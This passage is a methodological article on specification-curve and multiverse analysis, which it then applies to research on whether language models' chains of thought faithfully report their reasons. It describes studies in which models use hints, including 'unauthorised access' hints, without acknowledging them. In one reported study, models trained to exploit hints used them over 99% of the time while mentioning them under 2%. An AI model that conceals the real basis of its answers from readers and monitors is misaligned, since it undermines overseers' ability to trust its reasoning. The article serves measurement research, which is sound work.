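The second study, of 502 women, allowed 210 consistent combinations, and 88 of them (42%) gave a significant result for religiosity. That percentage doesn't support a verdict either way, so it is more useful to look at which choices the significant results had in common. For social attitudes, which the study also measured, the result was nearly always significant if women who gave the ambiguous answer counted as single, and almost never if they counted as being in a relationship. Statistics can't determine which classification is right. A clearer question would have removed this choice and reduced the 210 combinations to 70.

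Preregistration, which means committing to an analysis before seeing the data, stops a researcher from choosing the version with the most striking result. But it wouldn't have revealed this problem, because a preregistered analysis is still only one of the 210.

### Drawing the curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed a similar method with a standard plot and a test of the whole set of results. It has three steps:

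1. List the reasonable specifications. Each has to fit the theory, be statistically valid and differ meaningfully from the others. A researcher who analyses the logarithm of $x + 1$ has no need to try $x + 1.1$ as well.
2. Run all of them, or a random sample if there are too many, and plot the results.
3. Test whether the results as a whole differ from what chance would produce.

The plot has two panels. The upper one shows the estimates in order of size, from the smallest on the left to the largest on the right, usually with the significant ones in a different colour. The lower panel has a row for every option. Below each estimate, dots mark the options that produced it. Here is the same layout as a table, for four invented specifications of a truncation test:

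| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of answers that changed** | 9% | 11% | 24% | 27% |
| Cut halfway | • | • | | |
| Cut after the first sentence | | | • | • |
| First answer prompt | • | | • | |
| Second answer prompt | | • | | • |

The dots for the cut points are bunched at opposite ends, so where to cut makes a large difference to the result. The dots for the answer prompts alternate, and changing the prompt moves the result by only two or three percentage points.

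Simonsohn and colleagues' main example was a 2014 paper by Jung, Shavitt and others, who reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They suggested that people find these names less threatening and so take fewer precautions. They analyzed 92 storms after excluding the two deadliest, Katrina and Audrey. Four published critiques soon argued for different analyses.

Simonsohn and colleagues built 1,728 specifications instead of trying to settle which side was right. They varied which extreme storms to exclude, whether to rate a name's femininity on a scale or as male or female, which type of regression to run, what to control for, and whether to let a name's effect depend on the severity of the storm.

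Even counting the specifications involves a choice. The supplement to the 2020 published version of *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson) lists options that multiply to only 864 specifications, including six ways of excluding extreme storms. In *Visualizing vastness*, Krähmer and Young (2026) get 1,728 because they treat excluding storms with extreme death tolls (three options) and excluding storms with extreme damage (four options) as separate choices, which gives twelve ways instead of six.

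The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from about one fewer death to twelve more. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 were positive, but only 37 of those were significant. Krähmer and Young report the same counts for the 2020 version. Simonsohn and colleagues remark that the journal could have published nearly 1,700 letters showing that the effect disappears, and 37 replies showing that it is robust.

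The lower panel shows that a negative estimate needed an unusual combination of choices, including a simpler regression model, damage measured on a logarithmic scale and no control for the year. *Boba* (2020), a paper about software for running multiverse analyses, traces some of the largest estimates to another combination: the simpler model with raw damage figures and no storms excluded. A row of dots can hide this kind of joint effect. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) reports that the choice between raw and logarithmic damage has almost no effect on average and matters only in combination with other choices.

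Krähmer and Young point out that the lower panel also becomes hard to read with more than about 200 or 300 specifications. Simonsohn and colleagues plotted only the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and a random 200 of the remaining 1,628. This selection keeps the extremes but makes them look far more common than they are. Krähmer and Young propose replacing the sorted estimates with a smooth curve that shows how common each size of estimate is. In the panel below, estimates of similar size share a column, and darker shading marks the options that are more common among them.

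### Testing the whole set against chance

All 1,728 analyses use nearly the same storms, so they are far from independent. That 1,704 of them agree on the direction of the effect is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem. If the deadliest storms happened to have feminine names, most of the specifications would give a positive estimate for that reason, and running more specifications would not add any storms to the data.

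No simple formula gives the p-value of a set of overlapping analyses, so Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes to create datasets in which they knew names had no effect. Each storm kept its deaths, damage, year and wind speed, but got a random storm's name. They then ran all 1,728 specifications on each of 500 shuffled datasets. Because the specifications overlap in the shuffled data just as they do in the real data, the results show how much agreement between specifications to expect from chance.

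In 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, at least 37 specifications were significant and pointed in the majority direction. The p-value for the real data is therefore 425/500 = .85, so 37 significant results would be common even if names had no effect. *Boba* compares each estimate with its own null distribution and finds only 3 of the 1,728 outside the middle 95%.

The contrasting example is a 2004 field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Some had distinctively Black names, such as Jamal or Lakisha, and others had names like Greg or Emily. They reported that applicants with Black names got fewer calls from employers and benefited less from a better résumé. Simonsohn and colleagues tested both claims using every combination of two regression models, three samples (men, women or both) and fifteen measures of résumé quality, for a total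 of 90 specifications.

They summarised each curve in three ways and compared each summary with the shuffled datasets. These are the results from the 2015 working paper:

| Finding | Median estimate | Predicted direction | Predicted direction and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names cause more deaths | 1.63 more deaths (p = .459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = .156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = .85) |
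| Black names get fewer calls | 3.1 percentage points fewer (p < .002) | 90 of 90 (p = .125) | 85 of 90 (p < .002) |
| Black names benefit less from a better résumé | 2.0 percentage points less (p = .030) | 79 of 90 (p = .13) | 13 of 90 (p = .162) |

The evidence that Black names get fewer calls is strong, because none of the 500 shuffled datasets had as large a median effect or as many significant results as the real data. The second résumé finding passes only one of the three tests, so the evidence for it is weak.

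One p-value in the middle row shows how much the specifications overlap. All 90 estimates pointed in the predicted direction, yet p is .125. Simonsohn and colleagues count a shuffled dataset that ties with the real one as half, and none can exceed 90 out of 90, so this p-value means that about a quarter of the shuffled datasets also had all 90 estimates pointing the same way. If the estimates had been independent, the probability of all 90 agreeing in a shuffled dataset would have been $2 \times 0.5^{90}$, or less than one in a trillion trillion.

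The figure of 85 out of 90 also makes the first résumé finding, that Black applicants get fewer calls, look more robust than it has been shown to be. Simonsohn and colleagues used the same 90 specifications for both findings for convenience, and acknowledge that they suit the second one better. The specifications include fifteen ways of measuring résumé quality, which are a demanding test of the second finding, that quality helps Black applicants less. Changing the measure was unlikely to affect the first finding, because the experiment assigned names at random. That partly explains the high share of significant results, though the small p-value is sound.

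### When shuffling works

A shuffling test can be reliable even when some of the individual analyses aren't. Simonsohn and colleagues showed this with simulated data that had no real effect and violated the assumptions of their regression model. They tried five versions of the regression, and each gave a false positive more than 40% of the time. When they tested the five together against resampled data, the false-positive rate was about 5%, as it should be. Faulty specifications also produce too many significant results in the resampled data, so the comparison remains fair.

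The test requires that any case could have received any label. The résumés meet this condition because the researchers assigned the names at random. The hurricanes meet it less well. Simonsohn and colleagues note that before 1979 all the names were of one gender, so an earlier storm could not have received a name of the other gender. Shuffling names across all years breaks their link to the period as well as their link to deaths. For data without random assignment, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which builds artificial datasets by drawing repeatedly from the real one.

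The choice of summary also affects whether a test detects an effect. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) criticises tests based on the median estimate, because the true median can be zero even when some specifications detect a real effect. Suppose an effect exists in 30 of 90 specifications and the other 60 measure something unaffected. A test of the median would almost certainly miss the effect, while a test that counts significant results has a better chance of finding it. Researchers should therefore choose the summary before they see the curve, so that they can't pick one to suit the result.

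No test of the curve can show that the specifications were well chosen. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that different experts will choose different specifications and get different curves.

### Related terms

Several older names refer to overlapping methods. In *Multicurious*, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) suggest using "multiverse analysis" as the general term for any transparent and systematic version of the approach. They treat the specification curve as one way to display a multiverse that puts more emphasis on testing the results jointly.

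In a robustness check, a researcher usually tries some alternatives to the main analysis and reports whether the result holds. A multiverse analysis differs in how she picks the alternatives. Short and colleagues cite a review of robustness footnotes in sociology papers, which found that authors often didn't justify their alternatives or choose them systematically. A researcher can therefore select favourable robustness checks just as she can select a favourable main result.

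Vibration of effects is how much an estimate varies across alternative analyses. It mostly concerns the structure of the statistical model, such as which variables to control for, and less often how researchers prepare the data. One way to measure it is to divide the largest estimate by the smallest, so estimates from 2 to 6 have a ratio of 3. The ratio doesn't show whether most estimates are near 2 or near 6, or which analysis choices lead to the lower and higher estimates.

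In a many-analysts study, several researchers or teams independently analyse the same data to answer the same question. This reveals choices that a single team might not think of, but each team usually contributes only one combination of choices. If two teams differ in five choices, nobody can tell which choice caused their results to differ.

AI agents now make this kind of study much easier to run. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) presents agents' results as specification curves. In one test, agents received the written method of a human team that had studied whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agents could depart from the method where they thought it was warranted. Their estimates clustered around the human team's, but the agents differed in choices that the team's report did not specify, so even a published method can leave room for more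 than one specification.

### A multiverse with language models in it

A multiverse can also include choices about language models. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a study by Birkenmaier and Lechner of how German politicians present themselves in speeches, social media posts and interviews. The original study used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to label sentences that convey communion (warmth and concern for others). Politicians from left-leaning parties conveyed it more often.

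Linde and colleagues identified 960 ways to do the analysis. The total isn't a simple product, because some choices arise only with certain methods of labelling:

| Labelling method | Versions of the method | Other choices | Specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 4 models × 2 system prompts × 3 task prompts = 24 | 2 definitions of the trait × 3 samples of sentences × 2 statistical tests = 12 | 288 |
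| Training a conventional classifier or a smaller language model | 16 + 12 = 28 | The same 12 × 2 mixes of training data = 24 | 672 |

Linde and colleagues left DeepSeek-V3 out of the multiverse because they considered models hosted by outside companies impossible to reproduce. They therefore tested whether the finding holds with other methods, but did not check the original result.

They plotted the two statistical tests separately. One compares party averages and the other models individual sentences, so a single curve would have mixed estimates of two different quantities.

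Most estimates had the same direction as the original. When the sample was 300 sentences from each of seven parties, most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. That isn't strong evidence against the finding, because this sample had 2,100 sentences, compared with 15,000 in the original, and smaller samples give less certain estimates even when the effect is the same.

The labelling method made a larger difference than most other choices. Two of the prompted models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, consistently gave much lower estimates than the other methods. Some models also often failed to give a usable label, sometimes because they did not follow the required format. Teuken failed on more than half of the texts in every specification, while Gemma 3 failed on less than 1%.

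These failures were not spread evenly across the parties. If a model fails more often on one party's sentences, dropping the failures changes which of that party's sentences count, and can create or hide a difference between parties. Tests of reasoning have the same problem if an edit makes a model more likely to ramble or refuse to choose an option, because discarding those responses could change the edit's measured effect. Linde and colleagues show the failure rate alongside each estimate, a practice worth copying.

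## How much faithfulness results already change with the method

Researchers who study chains of thought have also varied their methods, though usually one choice at a time. Scoring is the easiest choice to vary because they can score the same saved reasoning in several ways without running the model again. The largest comparison of scoring methods concerns whether models acknowledge hints.

### Where the 39% for DeepSeek-R1 came from

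The often-quoted finding that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints 39% of the time comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Anthropic researchers added hints to questions for R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some hints quoted a Stanford professor, some put the answer in fake metadata, and some told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Some hints pointed to the right option and some to a wrong one.

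Averaged over all types of hint, R1 mentioned the hints it had used 39% of the time and Claude 25%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. A study that used only that group would have concluded that Claude was more open than R1 about using hints.

The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing wrong answers suggested by hints. The models learned to use the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of these settings they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Anthropic cautions that the questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning. On harder tasks, it might be more difficult for a model to leave out its real reasons.

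### Three scores for the same text

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Richard Young (2026), who is not Krähmer's co-author on plotting specification curves, scored 10,276 chains of thought in three ways. The chains come from a companion study, *Lie to Me*, in which 12 open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, and Young kept the cases where the model switched to that option. This happened in about a third of the runs with the five hint types used here.

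| Scoring method | How it works | Share of chains that acknowledge the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | Looks for any of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Patterns plus panel | Sends chains with no match to three language models, which vote | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reads every chain and judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The highest and lowest rates differ by 12.9 percentage points. The text was identical, so the whole difference comes from the scoring.

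The size of the disagreement depends on the hint:

| Hint | Cases | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion (sycophancy) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| An answer key in metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 |
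| The automatic grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 |

The table leaves out the patterns-only method because Young's figures for it conflict. The figures by hint type average 81.9%, but the overall rate is 74.4%. The figures by model match the overall rate.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two scorers agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

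$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases where both scorers give the same verdict, and $p_e$ is the share where they would agree if they gave verdicts independently, each at its usual rate. For the professor hints, one scorer accepted 97.3% of chains and the other 53.9%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461 ≈ 0.537. Actual agreement was 0.565, so kappa is (0.565 − 0.537)/(1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06.

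The low kappa mostly reflects a difference in strictness rather than guessing by either scorer. The panel method accepted 883 chains that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only 2 that the panel method rejected. Given how many chains each accepted in total, kappa could not have been much higher than 0.06.

For the grader hints, the two methods' overall rates are less than 3 percentage points apart, even though the methods disagreed on 543 chains. Most of those disagreements cancel out in the totals because 313 went in one direction and 230 in the other.

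### A comparison that changes sign

The choice of scoring method can also change which model looks better. Here is the difference in acknowledgement between two of Young's models, Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B, laid out as a specification curve with three points:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-27B minus OLMo-3.1-32B** | −12.7 points | +27.0 points | +31.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | • | | |
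| Patterns plus panel | | • | |
| Patterns only | | | • |

Chance variation between cases is too small to explain the change of sign. If the cases were independent, each difference would have a 95% margin of error of 3 or 4 points. The true margins are somewhat wider, because up to five of a model's cases can come from the same question.

Two of the three estimates favour Qwen, but those two aren't independent. The panel method accepts everything that the patterns accept, so the two methods agree on most chains. Qwen's position depends heavily on the professor hints, where Sonnet accepted only 24.2% of Qwen's chains, compared with 96.4% for the grader hints.

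This is also the most extreme pair in the data. Of the 66 pairs of models, 15 change order between the panel method and Sonnet. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.67, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90, so 12 models are too few to show how stable such rankings usually are.

### Mentioning a hint and giving it as a reason

Young attributes the disagreement to different standards. The patterns check whether a chain mentions the hint, while Sonnet had to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the chain relies on it to reach the answer.

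Suppose a model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and concludes that it also arrives at B. The patterns accept this chain because it mentions the professor. Sonnet rejects it because the chain presents the professor's view as a coincidence. With metadata hints, Sonnet sometimes accepted more chains than the patterns did, because it counted vague phrases such as "expected format" that none of the patterns covered.

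Both standards are reasonable, but they suit different readers. The model in the chemistry example had switched to B after seeing the hint, so its chain is misleading about why it chose B. That matters more to a doctor checking a diagnosis than to a monitor, for whom a mention of the hint may be enough. Young calls the stricter standard "dependence", but applying it means judging the chain's wording, not testing for causal dependence.

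The difference between the two standards can't explain every disagreement, because *Lie to Me* gave the panel and Sonnet the same load-bearing instructions. Even so, in 722 cases Sonnet accepted a chain that matched no pattern and that the panel had rejected. One possible cause is that Sonnet read more of each chain than the panel, which received only 4,000 characters.

The choice of judge may also help explain why R1's score varies so much between studies. *Lie to Me* puts it at 74.8% with Sonnet as judge and 94.8% with the panel method, while Anthropic reported 39%. To explain the gap, the paper suggests that its hints were more explicit, that the version of R1 may have changed, and that its Sonnet judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. When researchers later had an older and a newer Claude model judge the same R1 chains, the older one, Claude 3 Opus, gave a much lower figure,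 close to 39%.

Another difference is that Anthropic mixed correct and wrong hints, while Young used only wrong ones. In 2026 tests of thirty models, every model acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from the design. A correct hint can only change an answer that was wrong without it, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second try, regardless of the hint. The gap fell to 19 points when researchers dropped questions that a model ever got right unaided in five attempts, and to 21 points when they kept those questions but counted any mention of the hint as acknowledgment. All thirty models still acknowledged wrong hints more often under either change. For many of them, however, researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning.

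Results also depend on which part of the output a scorer reads. Using simple keyword lists, *Lie to Me* found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A developer who reads the reasoning would judge this model's openness very differently from a user who sees only the response.

Young had no human labels to compare with the three methods, so the study can't show which rate is closest to the truth. All three methods also use only the text, so they can't show whether a hint changed the answer through the written reasoning or by some other route.

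### Hints that work through the text without appearing in it

In Zaman and Srivastava's experiment, described in the first section, the type of hint affected whether the direct effect or the effect through the text was larger. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata hints, which state the answer outright, while the effect through the text was generally larger when black squares marked the hinted option.

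They gave two other tests to chains that omitted the hint. One replaces the chain with an ellipsis. The other, called unlearning, adjusts the model's weights to make it forget the content of one reasoning step, then checks whether the answer it gives without a chain has changed. On every dataset and with every hint, at least half of Llama-3.2-3B's eligible chains passed the unlearning test. Gemma-3-4B showed the opposite pattern, scoring relatively high on the ellipsis test and low on unlearning.

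These two pass rates come from largely different chains. The unlearning test only works when the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning. In most of those cases, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis also leaves the answer unchanged, so a chain that passes the ellipsis test will often be ineligible for the unlearning test.

Zaman and Srivastava found that the number of attempts matters as well. They sampled each model's reasoning 128 times per question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ chains would mention the hint. If $c$ out of $n$ chains that ended in the hinted answer mention it, the estimate is

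$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor hint and 16 attempts, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 90%. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and for all three the figure barely rose with the metadata and black-square hints. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that many chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. They argue that if models mentioned hints at random, the rates for different hints would rise similarly.

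That argument is weaker than it looks, because small differences in how often a model mentions a hint in a single chain can become large differences over many attempts. A model that mentions a hint in 12% of its chains has an 87% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. For a hint it mentions in 0.5% of its chains, the chance is only 8%. The 90% figure is also of little use to someone who wants to know whether the one chain they are reading is complete.

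### Editing the text and editing the network

Most tests of causal dependence edit the text of the model's reasoning. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared this with editing the model's internal state on the same questions. Each question required the model to combine two to six facts about invented names. In a made-up example, a prompt says that Blim's guard is Tarn, Tarn's brother is Osk and Wex's brother is Yulo, then asks for the brother of Blim's guard. The model writes "Tarn" as its first step and answers Osk. If someone changes that step to "Wex", a model that relies on the step should answer Yulo.

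The text edit changes the name from "Tarn" to "Wex" and has the model continue. For the internal edit, called activation patching, the researcher first does a second run with a prompt altered so that the model writes "Wex" itself. The researcher then saves the network's internal values at that word and copies them into the original run, where the text still reads "Tarn". Either edit counts as successful only if the model gives the predicted answer.

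For Qwen3-4B, the text edit worked in 88.2% of cases and the internal edit in 76.9%. Copying the same values to a random position worked in 11.3%. In 111 cases only the text edit worked, and in 14 only the internal edit did. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the stated steps, and recommend treating scores from text edits as upper bounds.

A weaker internal edit may explain part of the gap. To estimate the most that method could achieve, the researchers patched the original fact in the prompt, and even this succeeded in only 83% of cases. The result also depends on which layer they patch. Success was 78.3% at the fourth of the model's 36 layers, but the effect had disappeared by the twentieth. The choice of layer is therefore a specification in internal tests, and it can change the conclusion from strong dependence to none.

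On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the internal edit succeeded in 68.4% of cases on two-step problems and 29.7% on six-step problems. The text edit also succeeded less often on longer problems, but its success rate stayed 9 to 19 points above the internal edit's. Both models are small, and the questions were simple lookups, so the gaps may differ for larger models or ordinary reasoning.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, compared text edits with unlearning. They call measures "contextual" if they are based on the text or prompt, and "parametric" if they are based on the model's weights. They trained three small models to score better on one measure and checked whether the others improved too, as they should if the measures capture the same property.

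Training for the unlearning test raised scores on contextual measures in 24 of 30 comparisons on a set of elementary science questions, and in 23 of 25 on a set of logic questions. Training for a text edit raised unlearning scores in 40 of 48 comparisons. The four text edits were versions of Lanham and colleagues' tests. Training for one improved scores on another less reliably, in 45 of 72 comparisons on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions, when 36 would be expected if improvement and decline were equally likely. Training for the mistake test worsened scores on the paraphrase test in 8 of 12 comparisons, possibly because the mistake test rewards answers that change, while the paraphrase test rewards answers that stay the same.

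Several measures can improve together without measuring the same thing. Sun and colleagues score most of these tests by how far an edit lowers the probability of the model's original answer. That probability can't fall by more than its starting value, so an answer that starts at 0.95 can score higher than one that starts at 0.6. Training that makes a model more confident could therefore raise several scores at once, even if the model uses its reasoning no more than before. This is a real possibility, since accuracy on the science questions rose in every configuration.

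Sun and colleagues left hint tests out of their comparison because Young had found them so sensitive to the scoring method.

### Which answers to count

Some studies, such as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, include only questions that the model first answered correctly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) measured how much this filter matters. It used arithmetic problems for which a program could calculate what the new answer should be after an edit. A model passed if its answer changed accordingly.

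For GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model, including only originally correct answers raised the pass rate by 7.4 percentage points over 1,000 problems. The filter also raised it for the other three models. The size of the increase is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}$$

where $A$ is 1 if the model passes the test and 0 if not, and $C$ is 1 if its original answer was correct and 0 if not. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 problems correctly and passes the test on 720 of those, but passes on only 100 of the 200 that it got wrong. Its pass rate is 82% over all the problems and 90% over the correct ones. The covariance is 0.72 − 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.064, and dividing by 0.80 gives the 8-point increase.

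Harder problems could produce this pattern by making a model less accurate and less likely to respond properly to an edit. In Pan and Pan's data for GLM-5.3, differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of the increase, and the rest remains unexplained. Neither pass rate is wrong, but they measure different things. The rate over all problems is usually more relevant, because in ordinary use nobody knows in advance which answers are correct.

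### Twelve versions of one comparison

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full specification curve for edits to reasoning. The closest study is probably *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tested one comparison with four edits and three ways of measuring the effect. Among hint tests, Young's study comes closest, although it varied only the scoring.

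They expected models to depend more on their reasoning when they can't recall the answer. For questions about facts, that should happen more often in languages with less text to learn from. For maths and logic, models should need the reasoning in every language. The researchers gave 1,347 questions to four small models in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. For each type of question, they estimated how dependence on the reasoning changes when a language has ten times as much text. The table shows the slope for factual questions minus the slope for reasoning questions, so negative numbers support the hypothesis:

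| Edit | Drop in probability | Drop in log probability | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first third of the chain | −0.009 | −0.31 | −0.002 |
| Replace every character with a dot | −0.034 | −0.23 | −0.026 |
| Replace one word with its opposite | −0.016 | −0.17 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrase the first three quarters | −0.002 | −0.19 | +0.003 |

Eleven of the twelve estimates are negative, and seven are significant, including all six for the dots and the reversed word. The columns use different units, so a specification curve would need a separate panel for each.

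The largest estimate, −0.31 for truncation, gives weaker support than its size suggests. It comes mostly from the reasoning questions, where dependence fell in languages with less text. Dependence rose on factual questions, but not significantly. Missing answers may also distort the estimates, since the share of usable outputs fell from 97% in English to 35% in Yoruba.

Resck and colleagues calculated a p-value for each estimate separately by trying all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight amounts of text to the eight languages, much as Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names of hurricanes. The twelve estimates share the same models, questions and languages, so finding how often eleven would agree by chance would take a joint test that recalculates all twelve under each assignment.

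The paraphrases in this study changed answers twice as often as the reversed words did. Resck and colleagues therefore treated paraphrasing as a way to damage the reasoning, whereas Sun and colleagues expected a faithful chain to keep its answer when paraphrased. Using these paraphrases as the control edit and subtracting their effect would have made the effect of the reversed words appear negative.

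## Choosing which versions of the test to run

A researcher who plans to run many versions of a test has to fix the estimand first, because it determines which versions belong in the set. For edits to reasoning, a useful estimand is how much more often the answer changes after an edit that should matter than after a control edit:

$$\Delta = P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{edit}) - P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{control edit})$$

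An answer counts as changed if it differs from the one the model gave after its original chain of thought. The researcher also has to say which model and what kind of questions the result is about.

*What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, describes a multiverse analysis in political science whose results varied widely with the choice of statistical model. The analysis had not made clear which quantity it was estimating, so its range of results mixed uncertainty about that choice with uncertainty about the estimate itself. When Katrin Auspurg redid the analysis in 2025 with one clear estimand, many of the models no longer seemed justified, and those models had produced much of the variation.

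Mixing estimands can be reasonable for a critic who wants to show how much freedom other researchers had, if those researchers could plausibly have switched between them. Mixing doesn't help someone who wants to learn about a particular model.

### Which options belong together

Short and colleagues call a specification defensible if a researcher could justify it in peer review as the only analysis in a paper. Two defensible specifications may still not belong in the same set, because they can measure different things. Short and colleagues give the example of two common ways a psychologist can score a task, by the share of correct responses or by an index that corrects for response bias, such as a habit of answering "yes".

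Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, propose sorting choices into three types before looking at the results:

| Type of choice | What the researcher has reason to believe | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent (type E) | The options estimate the same thing about equally well | Vary them together |
| Non-equivalent (type N) | Some options are clearly better, or they answer different questions | Keep the best option, or analyse the options separately |
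| Uncertain (type U) | The options may well differ, but it is unclear which is better | Explore each option separately |

Options can be non-equivalent because some measure the property badly, because they estimate different effects, or because some give much less precise estimates. Orben and Przybylski's 2019 study of teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology illustrates bad measurement. Its multiverse included more than 15,000 shortened versions of its questionnaires. One of the full questionnaires had 25 questions and a reliability of about 0.80, where 1 would mean no measurement error, but Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single question from it has a reliability of about 0.14. Unreliable measures tend to make a real association look smaller.

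Applying the rule can greatly shrink the set of specifications. *The multiverse of universes* (Götz, Sarma and O'Boyle, 2024) lists twelve decisions for a study of whether a sense of purpose affects people's health. Three have only one option, and listing them is good practice because it shows readers what stayed fixed. The other nine have two options each, which gives 2⁹ = 512 specifications. But six of the nine are about whether to control for variables such as age and education, and Del Giudice and Gangestad point out that changing the control variables often changes which effect the analysis estimates. If the researcher fixes one set of controls, only 2³ = 8 specifications remain.

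### Nine choices, in order

The first choice is how to edit the reasoning. Truncating it or replacing it with filler tests whether the model needs its reasoning, while inserting a mistake tests whether the model follows reasoning that is wrong. These are different estimands, so removing and corrupting the reasoning are non-equivalent and need separate curves. Truncation and filler are more alike, but it is uncertain whether they are equivalent, because cutting a chain halfway leaves half the reasoning and filler leaves none.

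The researcher also has to choose the position and size of the edit. After an early edit, the model still has most of its reasoning to do, while a late edit may come after it has already written its answer. The same relative position can also fall at different stages of reasoning in different models. In Scalena and colleagues' data, Gemma 4 usually committed to an answer much earlier than GPT-OSS-20B, so an edit halfway through the reasoning comes well after commitment for Gemma 4 and close to it for GPT-OSS-20B. Larger edits also tend to do more damage. Different positions and sizes are therefore non-equivalent, and the researcher should either fix one position and one size or draw separate curves for the different choices.

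The edit can come from the researcher, a second model, another chain, or the model under test. *Thought Branches* supports using the model's own sentences. In its blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the text right after them, compared with 11.4% of sentences the model had written for that point. But if the edit is a mistake, a capable model may almost never make one on an easy question, whereas a second model can write one for any step. These sources are not equivalent, so the researcher should pick one. If she uses a second model, she can check a sample of the mistakes it writes and require that, say, 90% are actually wrong before she looks at any results.

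After changing a step, the researcher can leave the later text in place, have the model rewrite it, or delete it and ask for the answer immediately. Leaving it in place is a poor test. If she changes 13 to 14 in the triangle example but the next line still reads "5 + 12 + 13 = 30", the model can copy the 30. Having the model rewrite the later text lets it correct the mistake, while asking for the answer immediately is less like ordinary use. These two options probably give different results, and neither is clearly better, so the choice is uncertain.

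The researcher also has to choose how to elicit the answer and extract it from the response. Two prompts that both ask for a single letter are probably equivalent. She can check this on unedited chains, where both should give about the same accuracy and few unusable answers. The program that extracts the answer, called a parser, also needs checking. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a faulty parser used in a task that involved sorting news articles by topic. It looked for topic words in a fixed order, starting with "world", and picked up words that Claude Opus had only mentioned in passing. Correcting it raised the model's measured accuracy from 27% to 86% and lowered the share of steps whose removal changed the answer from 73% to 3.5%. The faulty parser was a bug, so it would not belong in a multiverse. The researcher should compare the parser's output with a sample of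 responses read by hand, then use one parser throughout.

Sampling temperature changes how the model behaves, so the researcher should fix it at the setting people use. A temperature of zero would also make a fresh sample useless as a control, because the model would write the same chain again. The number of samples affects only precision. If half of a question's answers change, the standard error of that rate is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / n}$, or about 16 percentage points with 10 samples and 5 with 100. Mixing small and large samples on one curve would add variation unrelated to the model.

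Whether an edit seems to matter can depend on the outcome measure. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) replaced a robot-control model's written reasoning. The model completed 89.0% of tasks with correct reasoning, 90.0% with gibberish and 91.0% with no reasoning, so the content of the reasoning made little difference by this measure. Yet for between 18.6% and 26.7% of edited chains, the model sent the robot's gripper different commands from those in the original run.

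For multiple-choice questions, a researcher can record whether the likeliest answer changed, or how far the probability of the original answer fell. If the original answer has probability $p$, a sampled answer differs from it with probability $1 - p$. For each question,

$$\Delta = (1 - p_{\text{edit}}) - (1 - p_{\text{control}}) = p_{\text{control}} - p_{\text{edit}}$$

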